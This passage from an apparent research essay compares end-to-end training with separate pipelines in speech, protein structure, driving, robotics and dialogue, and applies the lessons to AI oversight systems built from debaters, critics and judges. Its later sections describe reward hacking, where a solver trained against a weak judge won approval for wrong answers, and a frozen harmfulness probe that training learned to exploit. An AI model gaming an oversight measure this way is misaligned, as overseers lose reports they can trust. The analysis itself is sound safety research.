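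It lost information at two interfaces. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that systems of this generation reduced the alignment to summary statistics before the main prediction began. The predicted distances could also contradict one another. A network might put *A* 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from *B* and *B* 5 ångströms from *C*, but *A* 20 ångströms from *C*, which no shape can satisfy. The optimiser had to find a compromise, and the network that had predicted the distances did not learn from errors in the final shape.

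AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in the 2020 contest, removed both interfaces. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with two main stages. The "trunk" keeps one array of numbers for the sequence alignment and another for pairs of amino acids, and the two arrays update each other in each of 48 blocks. A structure module then places the atoms in space. The main training error compares predicted and true atom positions. To calculate it, the researchers line up the two structures at one amino acid, measure how far every atom is from its correct place, and repeat this for the other amino acids. Because each step can be differentiated, training can use errors in atom positions to adjust how the trunk processes the sequence alignment.

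AlphaFold 2's backbone predictions had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

AlphaFold 2 differed from its predecessor in almost every respect, so the contest result alone can't show how much joint training contributed. Ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient and retrain the system, give better evidence. In one of them, Jumper and colleagues stopped the error in the final structure from reaching the trunk. The trunk then learned only from auxiliary objectives, extra training goals such as predicting the distances between pairs of amino acids or filling in hidden entries of the sequence alignment. Accuracy fell more than when they removed either of those two objectives and left the final error connected. The intermediate goals therefore could not fully replace training on the finished structure.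 Removing the auxiliary objectives also reduced accuracy somewhat, so the most accurate system used both final and intermediate goals.

Joint training had also failed to beat pipelines before AlphaFold 2. *3 = 1 + 2*, a review of the field, identifies an earlier network called RGN as the first end-to-end predictor of protein structure. Jumper and colleagues note that such direct predictors had not matched the accuracy of traditional, hand-crafted pipelines. With its parts connected, AlphaFold 2's network used the evidence better than earlier ones had. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who created RGN and reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, argues in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that AlphaFold 2's unifying principle is the flow of information between components. He points to the two arrays in the trunk, which repeatedly correct each other, and to design features that help the network learn geometric relationships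 without imposing them as rules.

### Self-driving cars

A conventional driving system perceives its surroundings, predicts what other road users will do and then plans a path. *ALN-P3* (2025) notes that developers traditionally trained these tasks separately, and that systems trained on all three together have performed significantly better.

UniAD, a research system from 2023, played a large part in this change. It puts object detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning in one network. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), the modules communicate through "task queries", learned vectors that can represent things such as a tracked car or a stretch of lane. These vectors can carry more information than an object's bounding box and speed, and a planner uses them to choose the car's next positions. Each module still has its own task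 and output, so an engineer can inspect the map the system drew or the path it predicted for another car. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) regards UniAD as a conceptual turning point because its designers argued that perception and prediction should serve planning instead of being goals in themselves.

The UniAD paper tested the system only in open loop, comparing its plans with recordings of what a driver actually did. If the system plans to drift slightly to the left, the next frame of the recording still shows the car where the driver steered it, so the system never has to deal with the consequences, as it would in a closed-loop test in simulation or on a road. Good open-loop results are therefore weak evidence that a system can drive.

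Self-driving companies have taken joint training to different lengths. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Wayve trains a single model for the whole driving task and argues that this makes it easier to adapt to new cities. Tesla also moved to an end-to-end design. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company had preferred a modular system "because it was so much easier to debug", but had found it very difficult to codify human values. Someone who writes a planner by hand has to turn those values into stand-in goals, deciding, for example, how hard the car should brake to give a cyclist a little more room, while a network can learn such trade-offs from recordings of people driving.

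Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, combines joint training with elements of a pipeline. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned vectors and are trained together, using an error signal that passes through all of them. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, which engineers use to check its decisions, run simulations and score its driving. In the car, a separate validation layer checks each path the model proposes. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) divides the model into an encoder for sensor data, a vision-language model for unusual scenes, and a decoder that produces driving actions and predictions.

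Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, defended this arrangement in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks because even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view. Its cars have also driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, though a company's safety record depends on its sensors, testing and choice of routes as well as how it trained its model. The developers agree that a final error signal should shape perception as well as planning, but they disagree about whether anything outside the jointly trained model should be able to overrule it.

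### What stayed separate in speech and protein systems

The winning systems in speech and protein structure also kept separate parts. Lüscher and colleagues' jointly trained recogniser had an error rate of 4.4% on clean recordings by itself and 3.2% with a separately trained language model attached. The language model helped because it could learn from the 800 million words of text available for language modelling. The recogniser could learn only from recordings with transcripts, and the transcripts in LibriSpeech contain about 10 million words.

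Adding a language model to a jointly trained recogniser takes some care, because the recogniser has already absorbed a language model of its own from the transcripts. Prabhavalkar and colleagues describe a correction for this, which scores a candidate transcript *C* as

log *P*<sub>s</sub>(*C*|*X*) − γ<sub>s</sub> log *P*<sub>s</sub>(*C*) + γ<sub>t</sub> log *P*<sub>t</sub>(*C*)

The first term is the recogniser's own score. The second subtracts an estimate of the language patterns it learned from its training transcripts, and the third adds a language model for the new setting, such as a hospital. The weights γ<sub>s</sub> and γ<sub>t</sub> control the strength of these two adjustments. The correction recovers something like the separate acoustic model that joint training removed. A conventional recogniser doesn't need this correction because engineers can replace its language model.

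Google's 2019 speech recogniser for phones also kept some components separate. One model produced candidate transcripts as the person spoke, and a second rescored them. Another component favoured words that were likely in context, and Prabhavalkar and colleagues describe it as critical for accuracy on diverse queries.

The jointly trained part of AlphaFold 2 starts only after standard search programs have collected and aligned related sequences. Training does not adjust those programs, but the system depends heavily on them. Its accuracy drops substantially when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed two of the sequence databases, the average score fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. After the prediction, a conventional physics program adjusts the structure to remove impossible bonds and clashes, but this does not make it more accurate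 by the standard measures.

The jointly trained network was modular in another sense, because its designers could still replace whole blocks. For AlphaFold 3, they greatly reduced the processing of sequence alignments and replaced the structure module, but left the processing of amino-acid pairs largely unchanged (Abramson et al., 2024). Joint training did not prevent them from developing the next version in parts, although the new network needed its own training.

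### What the successes had in common

All three fields had many examples labelled with the final outcome. A transcript contains exactly the words that a speech recogniser should produce. Biologists had determined the structures of around 100,000 unique proteins, and a recording of a person driving includes the path that the car took. A system needs fewer examples when its designers build in more knowledge of the problem. AlphaFold 2 could learn from a limited set of structures partly because its designers had built facts about geometry into the network. DeepMind also used an earlier version to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, and trained the final version on a mixture of real structures and the more confident predictions.

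Speech and protein researchers also had a final measure that they trusted and could compute quickly. A program can count wrong words or measure misplaced atoms, and CASP's organisers could check the results on proteins that no competitor had seen. Driving lacks a single measure with both properties. A program can quickly compute how close a car stays to a human driver's path, but that is a weak indicator of safety. Crash rates measure safety more directly but take many millions of miles to establish. This may be one reason driving companies still disagree about how far to take joint training, and why Waymo kept a separate check.

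The third condition was that the training signal could reach every part that needed to improve. AlphaFold 2's designers met it by making the step that builds the protein structure differentiable. They kept conventional components where they couldn't do this or didn't need to, as with the sequence search.

Oversight methods usually fail the first two conditions, since people need them most where ground truth is missing and the final measure is a fallible judge. Joint training makes all parts of a system better at satisfying the final measure, so any error in that measure affects every part. Kenton and colleagues' baseline run produced reward hacking with only one model in training. If the debaters, the quotation checker and the judge had all learned from the same flawed verdicts, none would have provided an independent warning.

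Some tasks used in oversight research do meet the conditions. Mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with test cases provide both labels and a trusted score, so researchers could train a whole debate system on them. It is harder to tell whether such a system would still reach good verdicts on questions whose answers nobody knows. The results in speech and protein structure don't show this, because developers tested those systems on new examples of the task each was trained for.

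## Fields where separate components held their ground

In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) took robots that had learned to find objects in simulated homes and tested them in real ones. A modular system did well, while an end-to-end network mostly failed. Pipelines have also beaten jointly trained systems at extracting facts from text and holding task-oriented conversations, and they remain competitive in speech translation. The reasons differ by field, and only some apply to oversight.

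### Robots that left the simulator

Gervet and colleagues ran three systems in six homes, with 60 attempts each. In each attempt, a robot had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed in a home it had never seen. It succeeded if it stopped within a metre of the object before it ran out of time or had too many collisions.

In the modular system, a vision model labels the objects in the camera image, and a program uses depth readings to place those labels on a floor map. A learned policy uses the map to choose where to explore, and a conventional planner works out the movements. The classical system is the same except that it replaces the learned policy with a simple rule, "go to the nearest unexplored area". The end-to-end network turns camera images directly into movements.

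In the six real homes, the modular system succeeded in 90% of attempts, the classical one in 80% and the end-to-end network in 23%. In simulation, they had scored 81%, 78% and 48%. The paper's summary exaggerates the end-to-end network's fall because it gives the simulation score as 77%, which came from a different version of the network than the one tested in the homes.

The researchers chose it by trying four versions in one real home, with ten attempts each:

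| System | Success in simulation | Success in one real home |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, with the simulator's camera settings and a vision model trained on simulated images | 77% | 0% |
| End-to-end, with the real robot's camera settings | 71% | 0% |
| End-to-end, also with a vision model trained on real images | 61% | 10% |
| End-to-end, as above but without reinforcement learning | 48% | 30% |
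| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 90% |

The network with the highest simulation score never succeeded in the home, where the lowest-scoring one succeeded most often. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded success in the simulator, raised the simulation score from 48% to 61%, but successes in the home fell from three to one. Each version had only ten attempts, so that drop could be chance, but the overall pattern suggests that the networks were learning peculiarities of the simulator.

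Gervet and colleagues trace the problem to the images. A vision model trained on simulated images had a precision score of 0.45 on such images and 0.10 on real ones. The modular system's exploration policy had also learned in simulation, but its only input was the map, where a couch is a patch of cells marked "couch" whether the home is real or simulated. Interfaces discard information, which was a drawback in the driving and protein examples above, but here the discarded details would have misled the robot.

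The result is better evidence for a well-chosen interface, one that passes on only what stays the same between training and use, than for training components separately. The researchers did not test an end-to-end network that received object labels instead of raw images, and such a network might also have worked in real homes.

### Extracting relations from text

Relation extraction turns sentences into structured facts. Given "MORPA is a fully implemented parser for a text-to-speech system", a program should find the entities (MORPA, parser and text-to-speech) and then work out that MORPA is a parser and is used for text-to-speech. By 2020 most leading systems learned both steps jointly, because researchers believed that each step would help the other and that joint training would limit how much mistakes in the first step affected the second.

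In *A Frustratingly Easy Approach for Entity and Relation Extraction*, Zhong and Chen (2020) returned to a pipeline of two independently trained language models. The first finds the entities. The second processes the sentence again for each pair of entities, with markers inserted to show where each entity begins and ends and what type it is. On three standard datasets, the pipeline beat the best earlier joint systems by 1.7 to 2.8 points of relation F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false relations.

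Part of that lead came from letting the models read neighbouring sentences. Without that context, the pipeline led by 1.4 points on two of the datasets, and on the third it was 0.2 points behind a joint system that did use neighbouring text. A more direct test compared two versions of Zhong and Chen's system. When both steps shared one language model and trained together, the entity score fell from 88.8 to 87.7 and the relation score from 64.8 to 64.4. The second drop is small, but sharing brought no benefit.

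The researchers argue that identifying entities and classifying relations require different information from the same words. The words "is a" matter a lot for the relation between MORPA and parser, but hardly at all for the relation between MORPA and text-to-speech. A single shared description of the sentence has to serve every purpose at once, whereas the markers let the second model build a new description for each pair. When the researchers supplied the correct entities, this raised relation F1 by 5.0 points on one dataset and 7.4 on another.

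Errors still accumulated in the pipeline. On one dataset, relation F1 was 72.6 when the second model was given correct entities and 64.2 when it was given the first model's predictions. Zhong and Chen tried to make the second model more tolerant of mistakes by training it on predicted entities, but its score fell. Even so, the joint systems of the time had not reduced error accumulation enough to make up for what they lost by sharing.

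### Dialogue systems with labelled steps

A task-oriented dialogue system helps someone do a specific thing, such as find a Japanese restaurant in the city centre and get its phone number. A conventional system has four components, which interpret the user's message, track the requests so far, choose the next action and write the reply. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, assembled 16 systems from published parts. Four were pipelines that kept the components separate, ten merged some of them and two were end-to-end. A simulated user then tried to achieve 1,000 goals with each system.

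The best pipeline achieved 80.9% of the goals, compared with 48.5% for the best end-to-end system and 47.7% for the best partly merged system. With human users, the pipeline succeeded 62% of the time and the end-to-end system 23%. The gap was wider on harder tasks. When the goal covered three subjects, such as a restaurant, a train and a tourist attraction, the pipeline succeeded 69% of the time in simulation and the end-to-end system 12%.

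These figures make pipelines in general look better than they are. The winner used a trained language model to interpret messages, but hand-written rules tracked the requests and chose the actions, and its replies were selected from an existing collection. Replacing the rules for choosing actions with a learned policy cut success to 54.1%. Replacing the stock replies with a neural network that wrote new ones cut it to 43.0%, below the best end-to-end system. Some of the winner's success therefore came from the rules. Takanobu and colleagues attribute much of the rest to detailed labels, since the training conversations recorded what the user and the system were each trying to do at every turn, and pipelines could use those labels directly. The better of the two end-to-end systems also learned to predict these intermediate labels, while the other, which made less use of them, achieved only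 11.8% of the goals.

Testing the components individually would not have identified the best system, so teams that build components separately still have to test them together. The neural reply writer scored 51.6 on a standard measure of similarity to human-written replies, compared with 33.1 for the stock replies, yet using it nearly halved the whole system's success. Two published programs for tracking requests also swapped ranks when Takanobu and colleagues put them into working systems.

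### Speech translation and the changing lead

Speech translation has the longest record of direct competition between the two approaches. A pipeline, called a cascade in this field, transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript. A direct system translates the recording without transcribing it first. It can use tone of voice and emphasis, which a transcript leaves out, but recordings paired with translations are much scarcer than transcribed speech or translated text.

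At IWSLT, a yearly evaluation of speech translation, the best English–German pipeline led the best direct system by 7.4 points in 2018, 1.6 in 2019 and 1.0 in 2020 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. However, a direct system was slightly ahead in 2020 when entrants segmented the recordings themselves. *Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation* (Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, 2021) compared a pipeline and a direct system built with the same core technology. Professional translators corrected the output for 550 passages from talks in each of three target languages. The pipeline needed 28.7 edits per 100 words in German and 25.7 in Italian, compared with 30.2 and 26.1 for the direct system. Neither difference was statistically significant. In Spanish, the direct system was significantly better, with 28.2 edits against 30.0. The paper also found that people could not tell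 the two systems' translations apart.

Pipelines then moved ahead again in speech translation, unlike in speech recognition, where, as described above, joint training caught up and then won. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) note in *Hearing to Translate* that the IWSLT campaigns of 2024 and 2025 consistently favoured pipelines, especially those that combined a strong speech recogniser with a large language model. Language models had become very good translators, and a pipeline could adopt one without any recordings of speech. In the 2025 campaign, Koneru, Züfle and colleagues (2025), in *KIT’s Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025*, used a language model to merge the output of several speech recognisers before translating it. The same team built an end-to-end model for a different task, following spoken instructions. Entrants in 2026 were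 still using both designs.

Pipelines now compete with speech language models, which are language models with an attached audio encoder that lets them take in recordings directly. Papi and colleagues tested six of these models against 12 pipelines and four older direct systems on 16 datasets that included noisy recordings, regional accents and long talks. Pipelines were the most reliable overall, but two of the newest speech language models matched or beat them in several settings. On one standard test of translation from English, scored automatically out of 100, the best pipeline got 93.6, Voxtral 94.7 and Qwen3-Omni 94.4. The other four speech language models scored between 71.0 and 82.2. People can usually perceive a difference of about two points, so the newest models' lead on this test is slight.

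Papi and colleagues' results also show how much a single component can contribute. OWSM, one of the older direct systems, scored 51.7 on that test when it translated the speech itself, and 91.8 when it only transcribed and a language model called Aya did the translating. A better language model can also give a speech language model an advantage unrelated to how it handles sound. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) separates the two effects by pairing a speech recogniser with the same language model that is inside the speech language model under test.

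More data helps direct systems in particular. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) reports that a direct model beat a matching pipeline when both were trained on a full dataset, but not on part of it. In *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs*, Pareras, Gállego and colleagues (2025) made extra training data by automatically translating the transcripts of existing recordings into six languages. They then compared having a speech language model translate directly with having it write a transcript first, which usually works better. Direct translation improved more consistently as the data grew, and the researchers suggest it may eventually become more effective.

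A speech translation model that writes a transcript first is a compromise between a pipeline and a single integrated model. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) explains that the model produces the same intermediate text as a pipeline but can still use the recording while it translates, so a mistake in the transcript need not carry over into the translation.

### Why joint training can fail to learn

In these comparisons the joint systems learned their tasks, though sometimes less well than the pipelines. Joint training can also fail entirely. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) demonstrated this with deliberately simple networks. Each module had only 94 adjustable weights and had to copy a number from 1 to 10 through a narrow layer of four units. One module learned this easily. When Glasmachers chained several modules and trained the whole chain on the same task, each extra module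 multiplied the training effort by roughly ten. With five modules, eight of ten attempts still had not succeeded after a billion training steps.

The equation for joint training given earlier shows why this can happen. With *N* modules in a chain, the signal that tells the first module how to improve is

∂*L*/∂θ<sub>1</sub> = (∂*L*/∂*y<sub>N</sub>*) · (∂*y<sub>N</sub>*/∂*y<sub>N−1</sub>*) ⋯ (∂*y*<sub>2</sub>/∂*y*<sub>1</sub>) · (∂*y*<sub>1</sub>/∂θ<sub>1</sub>)

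where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the output of module *i*. Every factor between the first and the last depends on a module that starts out with random weights. If each of four untrained modules passed back a tenth of the signal, only a ten-thousandth would reach the module before them. What does arrive may also point in an unhelpful direction, because it describes how to improve the first module while the others are still useless. Glasmachers added four of his copying modules to a network that could otherwise recognise handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy. The combined network learned nothing, and even the layers closest to the image barely changed.

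In another of his experiments, a simulated robot had to plan five moves on a small board using two modules that depended on each other. One learned to predict what each move would do, and the other used those predictions to choose the moves. Each learned perfectly well when trained separately, provided the second had an accurate predictor. Trained together, they succeeded in only 47 of 100 runs. In the other runs, the robot ended up turning on the spot, which avoided penalties but kept the predictor from learning about the rest of the board.

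A debate system could get stuck in a similar way if the critic and the judge both started untrained. An untrained critic's objections carry no information, so the judge would learn to ignore them. The critic's reward would then not depend on what it wrote, so training would not improve it. Training the judge first on good objections, or starting with models that already argue and evaluate competently, would avoid this.

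Glasmachers calls his problems somewhat contrived, and larger systems have overcome the difficulty. AlphaFold 2's 48 blocks, for example, were trained jointly with the help of intermediate goals. Theory still suggests that learning only from final results has a general disadvantage. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) draws on a proof by Joshi and colleagues that, in the worst case, the number of examples a learner needs grows in proportion to *T* if it sees only the end result of a *T*-step process. For some simple models, learning from end results also becomes computationally intractable, while learning from the individual steps remains efficient.

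### Specialists trained apart and then combined

Language model developers have found a middle course, training copies of one model separately on different skills and then combining the results. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used distillation to do this for V3.2, a model it released in 2025. It trained several specialists from the same base model, each with reinforcement learning in its own domain, such as mathematics or programming. It then used the specialists to generate training examples for a single final model. That model performed only slightly worse than the specialists in their own domains, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

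In its last stage of training, DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences because, it said, a model trained on one skill after another tends to forget the earlier ones. NVIDIA trained a model on human preferences first and then on one domain at a time, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that later stages rarely harmed earlier skills and sometimes improved them. The two companies used different models and training data, which may explain the disagreement.

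Merging skips the extra training and combines the models' weights directly. In the simplest version, the merged weights are θ = λθ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − λ)θ<sub>B</sub>, where θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are the weights of two specialists trained from the same base and λ sets the balance between them. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha et al., 2024) compared training one model on a mixture of safety and general examples with training a model on each and merging the two. Merging improved safety by up to 10% and general performance by up to 8% relative to the mixture, though a single merged model may not achieve both gains.

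This is encouraging for teams that want to develop safety training separately from other training. It is less useful to teams that want to combine oversight methods, because distillation and merging both produce a single model, with no separate checker whose assessment could differ from its own. Averaging the weights of a debater and a judge, for example, would not produce a debate.

### How far the record applies to oversight

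Someone could draw three arguments from this record for keeping oversight methods separate. First, joint training needs a trusted final measure, which oversight usually lacks. Second, the model under oversight may learn to exploit errors in whatever measure is used instead. Third, the most serious failures are too rare to provide training data. All three are plausible, but these fields support them to different degrees.

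Relation extraction, dialogue and translation all had a reasonable way to score the final result, and pipelines still won many of the comparisons, so the lack of a trusted measure can't explain those wins. These fields often had too few examples labelled with the final outcome, but they had plenty of labels for the individual steps. Some oversight methods are in the same position. A program can check whether a quotation is genuine, and a test can show whether a bug reported by a critic is real, even when nobody can say whether a whole software project is safe. This argument applies less to interpretability, because people rarely know the correct description of what a model's activations mean.

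The robot experiment is the closest match to the problem of the missing measure. Success in simulation was easy to compute and related to the real goal, but training the networks harder on it seems to have made them perform worse in real homes. A weak judge's approval is the same kind of measure, and training on it led to reward hacking in Kenton and colleagues' baseline run.

The comparison with other fields is weakest on exploitation. A robot's surroundings do not adapt to its errors, and people do not usually choose their words to exploit a transcription program's mistakes. A model trained against an oversight method, however, changes in whatever direction raises its reward, including towards the method's errors. Keeping the method fixed and separate does not prevent this if its score is the reward. The frozen harmfulness probe described earlier failed in this way, and refitting it during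 training, a step towards joint training, worked better. The risk of exploitation therefore counts against some separate arrangements as well as joint ones. Comparisons on data that does not adapt to the system cannot show which arrangement resists exploitation best.

Rare failures are a reason to keep components separate, though not a decisive one. If a model misbehaves in one completion out of 10,000, a million completions contain only about 100 examples. In joint training, each example would show only that the whole system had failed. A team working on one component can produce failures deliberately and teach that component to catch them. But artificial examples can also be used in joint training, as Pareras and colleagues' machine-made translations were. In both cases, deliberate failures may not resemble the ones that occur in use, much as simulated rooms did not look enough like real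 ones.

### The case for joint training on checkable tasks

Supporters of joint training can answer that mathematics and programming problems do have a trusted measure. If the skills used to judge solutions (finding errors, explaining them and weighing objections) are general, a debate system trained jointly on such problems might also work on questions that nobody can check.

Supporters of integration can also point out that pipelines led in speech recognition until joint systems had enough data, and that in speech translation the pipelines' 7.4-point lead disappeared within about three years. Researchers who use those years to refine an interface between components may find that a jointly trained system no longer needs it.

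In speech translation, pipelines regained the lead from jointly trained systems when one of their components, the language model, improved for reasons unrelated to speech. Oversight methods are in a similar situation because they are built from language models that developers replace every few months. A team with a pipeline can try a new judge as soon as one appears, without the retraining a jointly trained system might need, but it still has to test the judge with the rest of the system.

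The historical argument also requires the supply of the right kind of data to keep growing. Developers can generate many mathematics and programming problems. But labels for questions that are hard to check require expert time and become more expensive as models take on harder work. The argument for joint training therefore depends on whether success on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to check.

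Researchers can test this on a small scale before committing to either approach. Gervet and colleagues found, with only ten attempts per system in one real home, that their simulator ranked the end-to-end networks in the wrong order. An oversight team could train several debate systems on problems with known answers, rank them, and then rank them again on a few dozen hard questions that experts had spent days answering. If the ranking reversed, more training on the problems with known answers would probably produce a worse overseer.

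## Tracing a failure to the component that caused it

Diagnosability, like accuracy, is an argument for separate components. It is how well people can trace a failure of the whole system to the component that caused it. Without it, a team may spend months improving a critic when the judge is at fault. Tesla's AI chief, who favours end-to-end driving systems, has conceded that modular ones may be easier to debug at first, and oversight teams could prefer separate components for the same reason.

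### Swapping in a perfect component

The usual test is oracle replacement, in which engineers take a case the system got wrong, replace one component's output with a perfect one, and rerun everything after it. Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022) gives the procedure for a pipeline in which A feeds B and B feeds C. If a perfect output from A corrects the final answer, the engineers attribute the mistake to A. Otherwise they try a perfect output from B, and if that doesn't correct the answer either, they attribute the mistake to C.

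Engineers learn more by trying the replacements in every combination. Take an invented debate system with quotations. Its "perfect" citation component always supplies the most relevant passages, and its "perfect" judge always draws the best conclusion that the transcript allows. The system's accuracy might look like this:

| | Ordinary judge | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citation | 70% | 88% |
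| Perfect citation | 74% | 97% |

Perfect citation alone adds 4 points and a perfect judge alone adds 18, but together they add 27, which is 5 more than the sum. The extra 5 points might come from questions where the judge needs a better passage and also has to notice why it matters. Because of those points, the credit due to citation is 4 points if engineers perfect it first and 9 if they perfect the judge first. The remaining 3% of failures must come from somewhere else, such as the debaters' arguments.

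Replacing components cumulatively can hide gains that depend on fixing more than one component. Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, use a made-up face-recognition system whose accuracy rises from 85% to 100% as he perfects six components in turn, keeping each one perfect as he moves to the next. The six gains add up exactly to the 15-point improvement, but only because any shared gain is credited to whichever component he perfected later.

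A replacement that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), which applies the test to a modular investment agent, classes such a result as "unresolved" because a later component that ignores its input would hide the repair. For example, a perfect critic would look useless if the judge ignored its output.

### Whether separate components make faults easy to find

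A learned model mixes its inputs, so when one input changes, the model may come to rely more or less on all the others. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by engineers at Google, summarised this problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Dividing a system into components does not prevent it if the components learn from one another's outputs.

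One of their examples is the correction cascade. A team has a model for one problem and needs a solution to a slightly different one, so it trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. Another team later adds a correction to the correction. Each correction model has learned the errors of the model below it, so improving any one model can make the whole system worse. In an oversight system, a judge that had learned to discount a critic that raised too many false objections might also discount a replacement whose objections were sound.

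The teams involved may not know about each other. If one team's model writes its predictions to a shared log, another team can start using them without telling anyone. A later correction to that model may cause an unexplained failure elsewhere. Sculley and colleagues suggest controlling access and keeping frozen copies of a signal for other teams to use until someone has checked the new version. Their paper draws on experience and doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

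*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured how repairs to separate components affected a working system that captioned photographs. A visual detector listed words for what it detected, a language model turned the words into 500 candidate captions without access to the picture, and a reranker chose the caption that best matched the image. To simulate better components, the researchers paid online workers to correct the word lists, remove captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and pick the best of the reranker's top ten. Other workers then rated the new captions.

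| Component that workers repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had wrongly expected the visual detector to matter more than the reranker. Although they had built the system from three separately trained parts with readable outputs, they could not tell by inspection which part was limiting its performance. They found out through the experiment, which cost $1,850 for 1,000 images with every repair applied.

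Repairing the components separately produced average gains that totaled 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 gained by repairing them together. Errors in individual captions were harder to trace. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence, so Nushi and colleagues could not assign the mistake to one component. Some repairs made captions worse. A team can therefore use averages to decide which component to improve, even when it cannot tell which one caused a particular error.

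Similar problems occur in pipelines of language models. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) studies four successive modules, each a model call, that rewrite a customer's request, plan, choose a tool and reply. It replaces each module's output with one from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tests whether the later modules benefit from the cleaner input or had adapted to the old one. Finding the faulty module does not settle which module to change, and the paper attributes this to the modules having adapted to one another's language.

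Separate measurements can still be informative. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three of five model pairings, and that two conditions both had to hold for it to help. The critic, tested alone, had to classify answers better than the judge did without a critic, and the judge had to treat the critic's view as a claim to verify. A team could check the critic's advantage before building the debate, but would have to run the two together to learn how the judge treats objections.

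### Assigning blame from written records

Failures can be hard to trace even in systems where several language models share a task and leave long records in plain English. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 such systems and asked language models to identify the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best result for the step was 14.2%.

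Part of the problem was that the logs contained what each agent wrote but not what it had read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded both for 220 failures, along with each system's design. Using the full record instead of outputs alone raised accuracy from 54% to 66% in identifying the responsible agent and from 17% to 30% in identifying the step where the failure began. Letting the investigating model rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33%. In one system with a central planner, the method located 52% of failures that began late in a run but only 8% of those that began early, because a bad plan may have no visible effect until much later.

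However, early faults can sometimes be identified. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traced the vast majority of unrecoverable failures in its pipelines to the plan made in the first step. Clear roles and recorded handovers can make such tracing possible.

Some failures may have no single right diagnosis. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs, and they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might accept its decision to start by writing code. The researchers argue that models have scored badly at finding faults largely because earlier tests accepted only one answer.

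Conventions about blame also affect the result. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact-checker. Under that rule, most wrong verdicts in a debate would count against the judge, even when the critic had argued badly. Oracle replacement avoids the question of responsibility by testing which repair would have changed the outcome.

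### A fault that training exposed in the judge

The debate-training study by Kenton and colleagues, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, shows how researchers can find faults in a system whose parts train together. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems, and learned from both roles. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. The solver's reward was *r*, the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. In one comparison run, the researchers instead rewarded the solver for matching the correct answers, which they otherwise used only for measurement.

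They tracked the reward, the solver's accuracy and the judge's reliability on problems kept out of training. To measure reliability they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* is the number of right solutions the judge accepted, *TN* the number of wrong ones it rejected, *FP* the number of wrong ones it accepted, and *FN* the number of right ones it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Simple accuracy could mislead here, because if 75% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is correct 75% of the time without distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones.

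The reward hacking described earlier occurred in the runs without a critic, where the reward rose while accuracy and the judge's reliability fell. Ng describes a test for finding which component is at fault. When a system chooses a wrong output over a known right one, the test compares their scores. If the right output scored higher, the search for a high-scoring output failed; otherwise, the scoring is at fault. Here the rising reward showed that training was finding solutions the judge scored highly, so the training algorithm was working. The falling accuracy showed that the judge was giving high scores to wrong solutions. Overfitting to the training problems could not explain the pattern, because it also appeared on held-out problems.

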